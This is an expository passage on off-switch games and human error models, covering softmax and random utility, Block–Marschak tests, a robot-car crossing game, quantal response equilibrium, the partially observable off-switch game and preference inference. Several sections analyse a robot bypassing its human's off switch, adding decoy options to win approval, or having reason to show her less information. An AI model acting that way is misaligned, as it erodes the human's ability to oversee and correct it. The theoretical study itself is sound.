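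McFadden questions the usual treatment by distinguishing *decision-utility*, which a person maximises when she chooses, from *experienced-utility*, which she gets from the outcome. He says the two can differ for reasons such as misleading descriptions, unrealistic judgements of probability, unforeseen addiction and passing whims. As a rough guide, he says that measuring welfare by decision-utility emphasises fair opportunities, while using experienced-utility emphasises fair outcomes. A robot respects the human's choices if it counts every shock as a taste, but if it counts none of them, it aims for the outcome it estimates to be good for her.

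The robot can also treat a share λ of each shock as the human's taste and the rest as error. Deferring in the example is then worth 1.46 + 1.16λ, and the robot should defer if λ is above about 0.46. A designer who is unsure how to interpret the human's behaviour therefore only needs to judge whether λ is above or below that threshold.

Some mistakes have an identifiable cause. Train (2015) shows in *Welfare calculations in discrete choice models when anticipated and experienced attributes differ* how to calculate consumers' losses when a product differs from what they expected, for example because of false advertising. The same method works for the robot's owner. Suppose her shocks are real tastes, but a flattering brochure makes a holiday worth −1 on average look worth 2. With β = 2, she still approves it 73% of the time. Deferring to her seems to be worth 2.63, but each approval brings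 her 3 less than she expects, so the true value is 2.63 − 0.73 × 3 = 0.43. If she knew the truth, deferring would be worth 0.95. The robot should still ask her, since switching off gives 0 and acting without asking gives −1 on average, but it would serve her better by correcting the brochure first.

### What repeated choices and crowds reveal

Watching the same person choose repeatedly can show whether her shocks last. If she stops the same holiday every day, she probably has a stable dislike of it. If her answers vary, the cause may be changing moods or independent slips, and how often she gives each answer won't show which.

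McFadden's calculations illustrate how much persistence can matter. He calculates the average benefit to existing buyers when the price of a product such as a tablet computer falls from $110 to $90. When the shocks are large, these buyers gain an average of $11.69 if every purchase brings a fresh shock, but $19.96 if the shocks persist. With fresh shocks, many of them wouldn't want the tablet the second time. The average gain over all consumers is nearly the same either way, $9.93 against $9.73. Likewise, a robot that has learned only how often people in general approve an action can't tell how well a particular owner's last answer predicts her next one.

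It also matters whether the data come from one person or many. *Revealed Stochastic Preference* (2018) points out that random utility can represent either variation in one individual's judgement or differences between people whom the researcher can't tell apart. Suppose a company asks 1,000 owners about a holiday and 731 say yes. Each owner might say yes 73% of the time, or 731 might always want the holiday and 269 never want it, with nobody making mistakes. In the second case, every robot should ask its owner, because her answer reveals which group she belongs to. A designer who fits a softmax curve to the pooled answers and calls β an error rate would have some robots book holidays that their owners consistently don't want.

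### Preferences as messages

Benavoli and colleagues put utility plus noise into a *signalling game*, in which a player with private information sends a message to a player who lacks it. Their example is a robot that cooks risotto for a human. She has a favourite amount of butter, which the robot doesn't know. The game goes like this:

1. Nature draws her type, which consists of a utility function over recipes and random noise.
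2. She sends the robot a list of comparisons, such as that she prefers 6.5 units of butter to 3.5. The noise affects the list.
3. The robot updates its belief about her tastes and considers a new recipe, x, as an alternative to the best one she already knows, o. It can use x at once, stay with o, or defer to her.
4. If the robot defers, she chooses between x and o, again with noise.

The robot's initial belief is a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over curves. Each curve is one way her enjoyment might depend on the amount of butter, and her comparisons make some curves more likely than others. Unlike the robot in the 2017 model, this one learns about her preferences from her behaviour.

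The human hardly chooses anything, however, because each type can send only one message, determined by her utility and her noise. She is closer to a source of data than to the sender in an ordinary signalling game, who considers how the receiver will respond and may prefer to mislead it.

Benavoli and colleagues consider dishonest messages separately. They argue that honesty is always best for a human without random noise, because the robot is trying to maximise her payoff. They allow an exception when noise makes her favour o although x has the higher utility. They write that her best move is then a message that makes the robot favour o as well. This message is best for her only if the noise is part of what she wants.

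Their payoffs treat the noise as error, because when x goes ahead, the robot receives the human's utility for x without the noise. The 2017 objection therefore applies again. Their definition of equilibrium requires the human's final move to maximise her own payoff, but with noise she sometimes picks the recipe with the lower utility. Adding the noise to her payoff would make her rational. But if the robot's payoff then included the noise too, the robot would never lose by deferring, and if it didn't, the two would have different aims.

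Their main result, Proposition 4.1, covers four cases:

| | Robot certain of her utility | Robot uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Rational human | Deferring is never worse than the alternatives | Deferring is always optimal |
| Human with noise | Deferring is never optimal | Depends on the amount of noise and uncertainty |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reached the same conclusions in 2016, but here the robot has learned its belief from data. Benavoli and colleagues interpret any failure to defer as disabling the off switch. That interpretation is strained when the robot only stays with the old recipe.

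In the bottom-right case the answer depends on three numbers. Let m and s be the mean and standard deviation of the robot's belief about how much better x is than o, and let σ be the standard deviation of the noise on each recipe. Taking the old recipe as 0, deferring is worth

m × Φ(m/t) + (s²/t) × φ(m/t), where t² = s² + 2σ².

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and φ(z) is the height of its bell curve at z. If m = 1 and s = 2, using x at once is worth 1. Deferring is worth 1.40 if her payoffs have no noise, 1.06 if σ = 2 and 0.92 if σ = 3. The robot stops deferring once σ exceeds about 2.35.

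The 2σ² in this formula is correct because her choice depends on the difference between two independent noise terms, whose variances add. But the paper's formula for the probability of each comparison divides the difference in utility by σ, when it should divide by √2 × σ. If x is better by 1 and σ is 1, she prefers x 76% of the time, whereas the printed formula gives 84%.

The slip would affect what the robot learns. If the robot used the printed formula to interpret a long list of comparisons, it would see her pick x 76% of the time and conclude that x is better by only 0.71. It would then put 0.71 into the correct formula for deferring and predict that she picks x 69% of the time, so it would think her less reliable than she is. The slip doesn't affect the four cases in the table.

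### Costs, point estimates and near ties

Benavoli and colleagues also add a cost for messages. The cost of the list she has already sent is the same whatever the robot does next, so only the cost of one more question affects the decision. A robot that is certain of her utility then never defers, even to a rational human, because asking would add a cost and tell it nothing new. An uncertain robot defers if it expects to gain more than the question costs. With m = 1, s = 2 and a rational human, it should defer if the question costs less than about 0.40.

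They conclude that a human who values the off switch shouldn't penalise the robot for sending messages. This advice helps if the designer set the penalty arbitrarily. But if the penalty represents the human's time, leaving it out of the payoffs would make the robot interrupt her more often than she would like.

A set of 1,000 simulations tested the model with actual learning methods. Each simulation drew a random utility function for the human and generated 30 noisy comparisons from it, with σ = 1. The robot then estimated her utility in one of four ways. One method produced only a single best guess, which the paper compares to using an ordinary neural network. The other three also measured how uncertain the estimate was, with varying accuracy.

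The robot with a single best guess never deferred. The other robots sometimes did, and they made broadly similar decisions even though some used much cruder approximations. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that it is better to measure uncertainty roughly than to ignore it.

The zero follows from Proposition 4.1, because the simulated human was noisy and a robot with a single guess acts as if it were certain. The other three methods gave similar results, which is more informative because it suggests that a designer may not need the most demanding one. But the experiment compared how often the robots chose each action, and Benavoli and colleagues give no figures for how much better off the human was. The simulated human also followed the noise model that the robots assumed.

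Benavoli and colleagues then replace the random noise with a limit on how small a difference she can detect. If two recipes differ in utility by no more than σ, she selects both, and her payoff includes a small penalty for imprecision. Otherwise she always picks the better one. A robot that knows her utility now loses by deferring only when the recipes are too similar for her to tell apart. Since it loses nothing by deferring in other cases, Benavoli and colleagues overstate the result when they repeat here that a human with bounded rationality can keep her off switch only if the robot is uncertain.

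This kind of human makes no mistakes when the stakes are high, and the mistakes she does make reduce her payoff only slightly. But a random utility model with normal or Gumbel shocks always leaves some chance of a large error. Neither model is obviously right for a supervisor who is slow or distracted.

### Menus with three or more options

With three or more options, replacing the human's payoffs u with −u makes every mistake the worst possible choice, such as the −20 hotel in the earlier example with hotels worth 5, 4 and −20. Adding Gumbel shocks to her payoffs avoids this. If β is 1, the owner picks the best hotel 73% of the time and almost always picks the second best otherwise, so asking her is worth 4.73 on average, even if the shocks are mistakes.

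Random shocks can also produce any ranking of the three hotels, whereas the −u device allows only the correct ranking and its reverse.

Independent Gumbel shocks also have a weakness, which comes from Luce's assumption about odds. Suppose a seaside hotel and a mountain hotel are each worth 3, and she chooses each half the time. The robot now lists the seaside hotel twice, under two names. Softmax predicts that she will pick the mountain hotel only a third of the time, although her actual options are the same. If the shocks are tastes and β is 1, the value of letting her choose also rises from 3.69 to 4.10. A robot that relied on this formula could make deferring look better by adding copies to the menu. To avoid this, the modeller has to give both copies the same shock, which requires a more general random utility model than softmax.

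### When no distribution of tastes can explain the choices

A general random utility model allows any probability distribution over rankings of the options. It can always fit the choice frequencies from a single menu, because the modeller can set the probability that an option ranks first equal to how often the human chooses it. With several menus, the same distribution has to fit the frequencies from all of them, and there may be no distribution that does.

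The test for this is a set of inequalities, the *Block–Marschak conditions*. Let ρ(a, B) be the probability that she picks option a from menu B. *Irrational Random Utility Models* (2024) gives the following sum for each menu A that contains a:

Σ (−1)^(number of options in B but not in A) × ρ(a, B),

where B runs over every menu that includes all of A. One starts with her probability of picking a from A, subtracts the probabilities for menus with one more option, adds those for menus with two more, and so on. If a random utility model is correct, the result is the probability that she ranks a above the rest of A but below every option outside A. It therefore can't be negative.

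Block and Marschak showed that every random utility model satisfies these conditions. According to *Frame-dependent Random Utility* (2025), Falmagne proved in 1978 that any choice probabilities satisfying them can be represented by a random utility model. *Dynamic Random Choice* (Li, 2021) also credits Barberá and Pattanaik (1986) with completing the result, and extends the theory to people who choose repeatedly over time. *A Conditional Probability Hierarchy for Stochastic Choice* (2026) generalises the conditions to arbitrary sets of options.

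With only three options, the conditions reduce to the rule that adding an option can never increase another option's share of choices. Someone who picks the seaside hotel from three ranks it above the other two, so she would also pick it over either one alone.

With four options, her choice probabilities must meet further conditions. Suppose she picks the seaside over the mountains 60% of the time, and adding either a city hotel or a lake hotel reduces this to 50%. Each hotel alone lowers the seaside's share by ten percentage points, so adding both can lower it by at most twenty, to 40%. A share of 30% would violate the conditions, even if no hotel's share ever rose when the menu grew.

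Real people can break even the simple rule. In the *decoy effect*, adding an option that is clearly worse than one of the others makes that other option more popular. Simonson and Tversky (1992), in *Choice in Context*, offered 106 people either $6 or a Cross pen, and 36% took the pen. When another 115 people could also choose a less attractive pen, only 2% chose it, but the share choosing the Cross pen rose to 46%.

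By the Block–Marschak formula, the proportion of people who rank the Cross pen above the cash but below the unattractive pen is 0.36 − 0.46, or −10%, which no distribution of tastes can produce. Softmax choosers would have kept the same odds between the Cross pen and the cash, so about 35% would have taken the Cross pen. With groups of this size, a ten-point gap is about one and a half standard errors, so the experiment is weak evidence by itself. But Huber, Payne and Puto had already reported effects of this kind in 1982.

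Passing the test doesn't show that anyone is rational, either. *Irrational Random Utility Models* studies choice data that pass but can be reproduced by a model in which nobody is rational. For example, three people prefer x to y, y to z and z to x, and three others have the opposite cycle. In each group, one person picks x when all three options are available, one picks y and one picks z. Because their preferences are circular, none of the six is maximising a utility function. Yet together they choose each option half the time from any pair and a third of the time from all three, as softmax choosers would if the options were equally good.

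The original off-switch game offers the human the same two options every time, so the decoy effect can't arise. It can arise when a robot suggests alternatives. To get approval for one hotel, the robot could add a slightly worse one at the same price. A modeller could account for this by giving the human different tastes for each menu, but then the robot, by choosing the menu, would also be choosing the tastes it is supposed to serve.

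## Analysing a human who reacts to the robot

A fixed policy π loses nothing in the off-switch game, because the human's best choice doesn't depend on what she expects the robot to do. But a driver at a crossing often has to decide before she knows what the other car will do, so her choice depends on her expectations, which in turn depend on how robot cars behave.

### A crossing game

In this original example, a human driver and a robot car reach a crossing at the same time. Each chooses to go or to yield without seeing the other's choice. The table gives the human's payoff, then the robot's:

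| | Robot goes | Robot yields |
|---|---|---|
| Human goes | −10, −10 | 2, 0 |
| Human yields | 0, 2 | −1, −1 |

The human's and the robot's interests partly conflict, since each prefers to be the one who goes. If both are rational, there are two pure-strategy equilibria, one where the human goes and the robot yields, and one where the robot goes and the human yields.

Let r be the probability, in the human's view, that the robot will go. Going is then worth 2 − 12r to her and yielding is worth r − 1. The difference is 3 − 13r, so a softmax human goes with probability

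h = 1 / (1 + exp(−(3 − 13r)/β)).

The robot's payoffs mirror hers, so it should go if h is below 3/13, or about 23%.

Suppose β is 1 and every robot car a human has met has yielded. She expects this one to yield too, so r is 0 and she goes 95% of the time. A designer measures that rate and programs the robot to treat it as fixed. The robot calculates an expected payoff of −9.43 for going and −0.05 for yielding, so it yields. This maintains her expectation, so new data still show her going 95% of the time and the robot keeps yielding indefinitely. But if she expected the robot to go, she would go only about once in 22,000 crossings, and the robot's expected payoff for going would be almost 2.

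The designer's figure is accurate only for a driver who expects robots to yield, and more data of the same kind would never reveal this limitation.

The robot can't easily discover the alternative by experiment either. With β = 1, it does better by going only once r is above 0.32. Suppose she has seen ten robots yield, and she sets r to the share of past robots that went. If robots now start going, r passes 0.32 after five crossings, but on average more than three of those end in a crash. A robot maker would do better to change her expectations another way, such as through a traffic rule or a signal that she believes.

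Whether the maker should want to do this is a separate question. The human gets 1.86 on average when she expects the robot to yield and it does, but about 0 when she expects it to go and it does. The off-switch game has no such conflict because the robot there works for the human.

Larger errors eventually make going a bad choice for the robot, even when she fully expects it:

| β | She goes, expecting the robot to yield | She goes, expecting the robot to go | Robot's payoff from going, if she expects it | Robot's payoff from yielding, if she expects it to go |
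|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 0.005% | 2.00 | −1.00 |
| 5 | 65% | 12% | 0.57 | −0.88 |
| 10 | 57% | 27% | −1.23 | −0.73 |

At β = 10 the robot does better by yielding, so she would be wrong to expect it to go. The equilibrium in which the robot goes disappears when β exceeds 10/ln(10/3), or about 8.3, leaving only the one in which it yields, which exists at every β. A modeller who assumed a rational human would find both equilibria and might program the robot to go, with bad results if the true β is 10.

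The β = 5 row is a reason to be cautious about these payoffs. The robot's best reply in that row leads to a crash in 12% of crossings, because the penalty for a crash is only five times the payoff for going first. Raising the penalty to 1,000 doesn't fix the model, because the softmax formula then makes the human's errors extremely rare, even if she makes them because she fails to look. If she goes without looking 1% of the time, the robot's average payoff for going is −8.02 (0.99 × 2 − 0.01 × 1,000), so it should yield.

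If the human sees the robot's move before choosing, the difficulty about expectations goes away. The modeller then needs only a fixed probability for her response to each move, and the robot faces a decision problem again. In this version, the robot should go if β is below about 7.2. *Game-Theoretic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Competitive Human Driving* (2026) uses this structure for a car that wants to cut in front of another. The car applies a softmax formula to the other driver's payoffs to estimate how likely she is to yield, then calculates the value of cutting in.

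### Quantal response equilibrium

The calculation for the human is an instance of a more general theory. In *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) studied games in which every player chooses better actions more often than worse ones and expects the others to do the same. In a *quantal response equilibrium*, each player's expectations match how often the others take each action, and a formula such as softmax converts those expectations into her own frequencies. (Most of this literature writes λ for 1/β.) They proved that such an equilibrium always exists, and that the softmax version approaches a Nash equilibrium as the players' errors shrink to zero.

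In the crossing game above, only the human errs, while the robot chooses a best reply. This is usually the right assumption when a computer does the robot's calculation. If both err with the same β, the equilibria in which one mostly goes and the other mostly yields disappear when β exceeds about 3.0. When only the human errs, the robot-goes equilibrium lasts until β exceeds 8.3. At β = 5, if both err, the only equilibrium left is one in which each goes about 40% of the time and they crash in 16% of crossings. A robot that makes no errors could still go at β = 5, provided that the human expected it to.

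McKelvey and Palfrey also used softmax errors to select a single Nash equilibrium in almost every game. When only the human errs in the crossing game, the only equilibrium at large β is one in which the robot yields. Following it as β falls to zero leads to the Nash equilibrium in which the human goes and the robot yields. This is a mathematical way to choose between equilibria, but it gives no reason to think that real drivers expect robots to yield.

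The random payoffs of the previous section carry over to games. If each player's payoffs include random shocks that only she knows, a quantal response equilibrium is an ordinary equilibrium between rational players who are unsure of each other's payoffs. McKelvey and Palfrey showed this for the softmax case. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018) point out in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* that this doesn't hold for every formula for choice frequencies, so some quantal response equilibria can't be interpreted this way.

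They also show how errors by both sides can add up, using an experiment by Cooper and co-authors. Two players each pick one of two actions. They get nothing if they pick the same one. Otherwise, the player who picked "tough" gets 6 and the one who picked "soft" gets 2. In the Nash equilibrium that treats the players alike, each picks soft 25% of the time. The softmax equilibrium with β = 2.5 predicts about 39%, and the players picked soft 37% of the time. The same β also comes close to the 20–25% cooperation rate in a prisoner's dilemma studied by the same experimenters. However, Goeree and colleagues warn that there is no general reason to expect one value to work in different experiments.

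Researchers now apply the idea to traffic. *EvoQRE* (2026) argues that simulations based on Nash equilibrium misrepresent human drivers, whose choices reflect noisy perception and limited thinking. It also notes that quantal response equilibria are hard to compute when cars can choose from a continuous range of movements.

### Whether the theory can fit anything

Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2008) show in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* that a good fit of this kind to data from a single game is no evidence for the theory unless the modeller restricts the errors. Without restrictions, the theory "can rationalize any distribution of behavior in any normal form game", provided that every action has some chance of being chosen.

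Suppose a driver is certain that the robot will go. Going is worth −10 to her and yielding 0, yet she goes 90% of the time. A modeller can fit this by adding a shock to her payoff from going, equal to +11 with probability 0.9 and −99 with probability 0.1. The shock averages zero, as the theory requires, but nine times in ten it raises the value of going to 1, so she goes. Here the shocks to the two actions are independent but have different distributions. They could instead have the same distribution but depend on each other. If the shock to yielding is equally likely to be anywhere between −55 and 55, the shock to going can be 11 higher than it whenever that stays within the range, and 99 lower otherwise. She again goes 90% of the time.

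Haile and colleagues say that this is not a criticism of quantal response equilibrium itself. They conclude that any test of it also tests the modeller's assumptions about the errors, so a good fit is informative only if the data could have contradicted those assumptions.

Goeree and colleagues reply that applied work almost always assumes independent and identically distributed shocks, and that this assumption rules out a lot of possible behaviour. With two actions, each shock is equally likely to be the larger, so the assumption excludes any player who chooses the worse action more than half the time, as the driver above does.

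Modellers can also restrict the choice frequencies directly. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, set four conditions:

- Every action has some chance.
- The frequencies change smoothly with the payoffs.
- Raising an action's payoff while the others stay the same makes it more frequent.
- A better action is more frequent than a worse one.

These conditions limit what can happen at the crossing, even without a softmax formula or a value of β. Suppose the robot chooses best replies and the human goes between 23% and 50% of the time. The robot would then yield, so going would be her better action, and she would have to choose it more than half the time. Therefore, no equilibrium has her going at a rate in that range.

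In a lopsided version of matching pennies, the four conditions allow only a sixth of all possible combinations of the two players' choice frequencies. Unlike Nash equilibrium, they also predict that a player will choose an action more often when her prize for it increases, as people do in experiments. The theory is much less informative in a prisoner's dilemma, where it allows any rate of cooperation below one half. Goeree and colleagues concede in their 2018 paper that this prediction does not have much content.

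With three or more actions, ordinary-looking errors can break the fourth condition. The 2005 paper gives an example with actions worth 1, 2 and 3, each subject to an independent normal shock. The shock has a variance of 10 for the worst action and 0.01 for the other two, so the player often picks the worst action but almost never the middle one. The paper puts the worst action's share at about a half, but these variances give about 26%. A modeller who gives some actions much noisier payoffs than others should therefore check that the predictions still make sense.

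Comparing behaviour across several games gives a stronger test. Haile and colleagues recommend this, assuming that the errors keep the same distribution when the payoffs change. If a driver goes 95% of the time when she expects the robot to yield, a softmax model with the same β everywhere makes the testable prediction that she will go once in 22,000 crossings when she expects it to go. *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis* (Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum, 2019) develops a test that doesn't need the softmax formula. With two actions, it amounts to checking that an action never becomes more frequent when its relative payoff falls.

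A prediction carried over from one situation to another can be very sensitive to how often she goes in the first. If she goes 90% of the time there, the prediction for the second changes from once in 22,000 crossings to about once in 1,500. The assumption of constant errors is also doubtful. Haile and colleagues report that a single error distribution fitted one set of experiments on the "traveler's dilemma" across different payoffs, but that a formal test on auctions rejected it and another study found that it predicted poorly across games. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Vehicle Unprotected Left Turns Considering Drivers' Bounded Rationality* (2025) drops the assumption for drivers turning across oncoming traffic. Its error parameter varies with the distance to the point where the cars could collide, on the grounds that drivers' rationality depends mainly on their sense of collision risk and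 on how they interact. That is plausible, but letting the parameter vary also makes the model easier to fit.

### Vanishing errors and mistaken expectations

An equilibrium passes Selten's trembling-hand test if its strategies are still best replies when everyone makes certain small mistakes, and remain so as the mistakes shrink to zero. Quantal response equilibrium does not require the mistakes to vanish.

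In the off-switch game, the test rules out the equilibrium that depends on the human's empty threat to allow bad actions and block good ones. If the robot defers by accident once in a hundred times, her plan affects the outcome, and she does better by allowing good actions and blocking bad ones.

At the crossing, both equilibria without mixing pass the test. If the human is meant to yield but goes by mistake 1% of the time, the robot still earns 1.88 by going and −0.99 by yielding. The test accepts an equilibrium that doesn't exist for a driver with β = 10, because it covers only mistakes that become negligible, and her mistakes don't.

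In *level-k* reasoning, the human's mistake lies in what she expects of the other players. A level-0 player chooses at random. In the simplest version, a level-1 player chooses a best reply to level 0, a level-2 player chooses a best reply to level 1, and so on. Players above level 0 make no errors about their own payoffs, but they may be wrong about how the others think.

A level-1 driver thinks the robot is equally likely to go or yield. Going is worth −4 to her and yielding −0.5, so she yields. A level-2 driver expects a level-1 robot, which would yield, so she goes. A level-3 driver expects the robot to go, so she yields. If a robot meets only level-1 and level-2 drivers and can't tell them apart, it should go only if fewer than 23% of them are level 2. A robot built to reason at level 2 would crash into every level-2 driver it met.

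What would help the human depends on whether she slips or misjudges the robot. A light on the robot car that reliably shows it is about to go would correct a level-2 driver's expectation, and she would yield. The light wouldn't be enough for a softmax driver with β = 10, who goes 27% of the time even when she is certain the robot will go too.

A driver may well have both faults. In *Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies*, Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer studied softmax players who differ in how strongly they respond to payoffs. In one version, the players know how common each kind of player is, while in the other, each underestimates how strongly the others respond. The second version includes, as a special case, level-k reasoning in which each player assumes the others are a mixture of lower levels.

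### A rational human with only part of the information

Expectations can matter even if nobody makes errors and both sides want the same thing. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) changes one feature of the original off-switch game. The human no longer knows everything the robot knows, so each has some private information about what the action is worth. Both are rational and receive the same payoff.

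In their main example, a robot writes code to delete some files. The human's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The code suits either the old version or the new one, and only the robot knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
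|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Suppose the robot always asks. On version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0, it is worth 2 on average, so she agrees. The expected payoff is 1.

The robot can do better by running old-version code without asking. This is worth 1 on average, while asking is worth −0.5 because the human would refuse on the computer where the code works and agree on the one where it fails. With new-version code, the robot should ask, because asking is worth 2.5 and running the code without asking is worth 0. The expected payoff over both kinds of code is 1.75, which Garber and colleagues show is the best possible.

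The robot therefore sometimes bypasses the off switch even though the human is perfectly rational. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply, because it assumes that she knows U_a. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that always asking is an optimal choice if the robot knows nothing about the action's value that she doesn't. They also show that the robot never needs to ask if she knows nothing about that value that the robot doesn't.

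The human in this example gives the same answers whether the robot always asks or asks only about new-version code, so the robot could have treated her policy as fixed. The full version of the paper (2024) has another example, retold here as a story about dinner, in which the robot can't treat her policy as fixed. The human had fish or meat for lunch, and only she knows which. A restaurant is serving fish or meat tonight, and only the robot knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Booking a table is worth 2 if dinner would differ from lunch and −1 if it would be the same. The robot can book at once, ask her, or give up on dinner, but it can't tell her what is on the menu.

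If the robot always asks, its question tells her nothing. Booking is worth 0.5 on average whatever she had for lunch, so she always agrees, and the expected payoff is 0.5. An optimal pair of strategies uses the question as a signal:

1. If the restaurant is serving fish, the robot books without asking. This is worth 0.5 on average.
2. If it is serving meat, the robot asks. She knows when the robot asks, so she concludes that dinner is meat. She agrees if she had fish for lunch and refuses if she had meat. This is worth 1 on average.

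The expected payoff rises to 0.75. Her best answers and the robot's best rule for asking now depend on each other. A designer who recorded her answers to a robot that always asks would find that she always agrees. If the designer treated that as her fixed policy, asking and booking would be equivalent for the robot, and it would never find the better arrangement.

Like the crossing, this game has more than one equilibrium. Asking only about fish works equally well if she expects it. But if the robot asks only about meat while she thinks it asks only about fish, she agrees exactly when she should refuse, and the expected payoff falls to 0, which is worse than if she had ignored the signal. Like the two friends choosing a concert, the human and the robot need a way to settle on the same convention.

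This game can also include human errors. If she understands the signal but answers as a softmax human with β = 1, the robot's question about meat is worth 0.75, still more than the 0.5 from booking at once. If β exceeds about 2.4, the robot should book without asking.

### What communication does

If the robot could tell her the menu, it could always ask, she would always choose correctly, and the expected payoff would be 1. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if the robot can pass on everything it has observed, there is an optimal pair of strategies in which the robot always asks. They also prove that if the human can pass on everything she has observed, there is an optimal pair in which the robot never asks. In the file example, either kind of message raises the expected payoff to 2, so a robot that never asks can serve her as well as one that always asks.

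Allowing more messages can never lower the best achievable payoff, since both sides could ignore the new ones. But a robot that can send the human more messages doesn't necessarily ask her more often. Garber and colleagues show that allowing the robot one extra message can take it from always asking to almost never asking. Allowing the human fewer messages may also make the robot ask less. When there are too few messages to convey everything, the robot's decision to ask also conveys information, and changing the available messages can change which cases it is best to ask about.

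More knowledge on the human's side can have the same effect. In a variant of the file example, the computer runs version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and there are two types of code:

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If the human can see only the first digit of the version number, the robot should always ask. She agrees on 2.0 and refuses otherwise, and the expected payoff is 1. If she can see the whole number, the robot should run type A without asking and ask only about type B. She then agrees on 1.1 and 2.0, and the expected payoff is 1.33. She is better off with more information, but the robot asks her less often.

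Garber and colleagues checked whether such effects depend on the human inferring something from the robot's questions by considering a human who ignores the fact that the robot has asked and decides only on her own information. In the full version of their paper, they compare her to a level-1 player and cite experiments in which people who can't coordinate beforehand tend to reason at level 1 or 2. The surprising effects of information remain, and giving this human more information can now also make the outcome worse, because she uses it without considering when the robot asks. A robot that could choose what she sees might then have a reason to show her less.

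The robot's best strategy is also much easier to find with this human. Her answers don't depend on the robot's rule, so a computer can work them out first and then quickly find the robot's best reply. Garber and colleagues prove that finding the best pair of strategies is NP-hard when the two players reason about each other, which means no known method is fast on every large case.

In their examples, the robot by construction avoids the switch only when this raises the human's expected payoff, so they don't claim that it is wrong to do so. But they point out that the model's payoffs may leave out some of what she cares about. If she also values being able to stop the robot, a strategy that earns 1.75 by sometimes bypassing her may be worse for her than one that earns 1 and always asks.

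## Estimating the human's errors and testing the model on people

The calculations so far have assumed a known β or policy π. In practice a modeller has to estimate these from people's behaviour, but no amount of behaviour alone can determine both what a person wants and what errors she makes. For example, a person who wants the opposite of u and always picks the best option for herself acts exactly like a person who wants u and always picks the worst one.

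### Telling goals from errors

Suppose an owner always lets her robot book seaside holidays and always stops it from booking mountain ones. At least three explanations fit:

| Value of seaside | Value of mountains | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −2 | She always picks the better option |
| −2 | 2 | She always picks the worse option |
| 0 | 0 | She follows a habit, whatever the holidays are worth |

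All three explanations predict the same choices, so a robot that starts out 99% sure of the first will still be 99% sure after a thousand bookings. Yet if the robot books a seaside holiday without asking, she ends up 2 better off if the first explanation is right and 2 worse off if the second is.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a general version of this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They split a person into a *reward function*, which describes what she wants, and a *planner*, which turns any reward function into behaviour and contains all her biases. Even if the robot already knows how she behaves in every situation, every reward function fits that behaviour, because there is always a planner that produces it no matter what she wants, as in the last row of the table.

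They add, from earlier work by Everitt and co-authors, that whatever the robot does, some reward function makes its loss at least half the largest possible loss. For example, if the robot tosses a coin to decide which of the two holidays to book, it loses 2 on average under either of the first two explanations, which is half the largest possible loss of 4.

The paper's main result is that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do to break ties, doesn't help here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Adding two minus signs turns "she wants u and picks the best" into "she wants −u and picks the worst", so the two programs are about the same length.

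Some absurd explanations are among the shortest. Any full explanation has to reproduce her behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. Adding "she would do this whatever she wanted" or "all she wants is to do exactly what she does" to that description lengthens it by almost nothing.

A realistic explanation has to specify how strong each of her biases is. They cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much those people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. They conjecture that such detailed explanations are longer than the absurd ones, but they argue for this only informally. The tie between u and −u doesn't depend on the conjecture, though it does require a sensible programming language, since a contrived one could give any favoured explanation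 a one-character name.

The robot therefore needs an assumption that it can't learn by watching the human, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a *normative assumption*. People often agree about what someone else wants and where she went wrong, so they must share such assumptions.

The mildest assumption about the human's errors is that she is right more often than she is wrong. In the softmax formula, this means that β is above zero, as every softmax model in the previous sections has assumed. Without this assumption, her approval rate would not determine whether U_a is positive or negative, because the formula gives a 73% chance of approval both when U_a and β are 2 and when both are −2. If the size of her errors is also known, U_a can be calculated from her approval rate. For example, if β is 2 and she approves 73% of the time, U_a must be 2.

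Her own statements can also break the tie if they are more reliable than her choices. But someone who gets everything backwards might describe her wishes backwards too. People's stated values also change with details as small as the order of the questions.

A third approach is to measure her error rate on a task whose goal is known. Suppose a company pays her for every faulty booking she catches in a training exercise, and she judges nine bookings in ten correctly. If she is equally reliable about her own holidays, her refusal of a mountain trip is good evidence that she doesn't want it. If she had judged only one in ten correctly, her refusal would be evidence that she wants the trip. This approach assumes that she wants the money and that her error rate is the same outside the exercise.

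### Fitting β to choices

A task with known payoffs is also the easiest way to estimate β. Suppose a supervisor judges 100 actions, each worth either 1 or −1 to her, and gets 73 right. The softmax formula gives odds of exp(1/β) to 1 that she is right, and the observed odds are 73 to 27. The estimate of β is therefore 1/ln(73/27), or about 1.0, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7 to 1.8. If she had got seven right out of only ten, the estimate would be about 1.2, but the data would also be compatible with random guessing.

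Now she judges 100 actions worth 3 or −3. With a β of 1 she should get 95 right, but she gets only 80. The usual way to combine the two sets of answers is *maximum likelihood*, which picks the β that makes all 200 answers most probable. This gives a β of about 1.9. A human with that β would get about 63 right at the lower stakes and 83 at the higher ones.

The fit is poor at the lower stakes, where she actually got 73 right. Her errors become rarer as the stakes rise, but more slowly than softmax predicts. Her 200 answers are about seven times as likely under a constant error rate of 23.5% as under softmax, which favours a constant rate but doesn't prove it.

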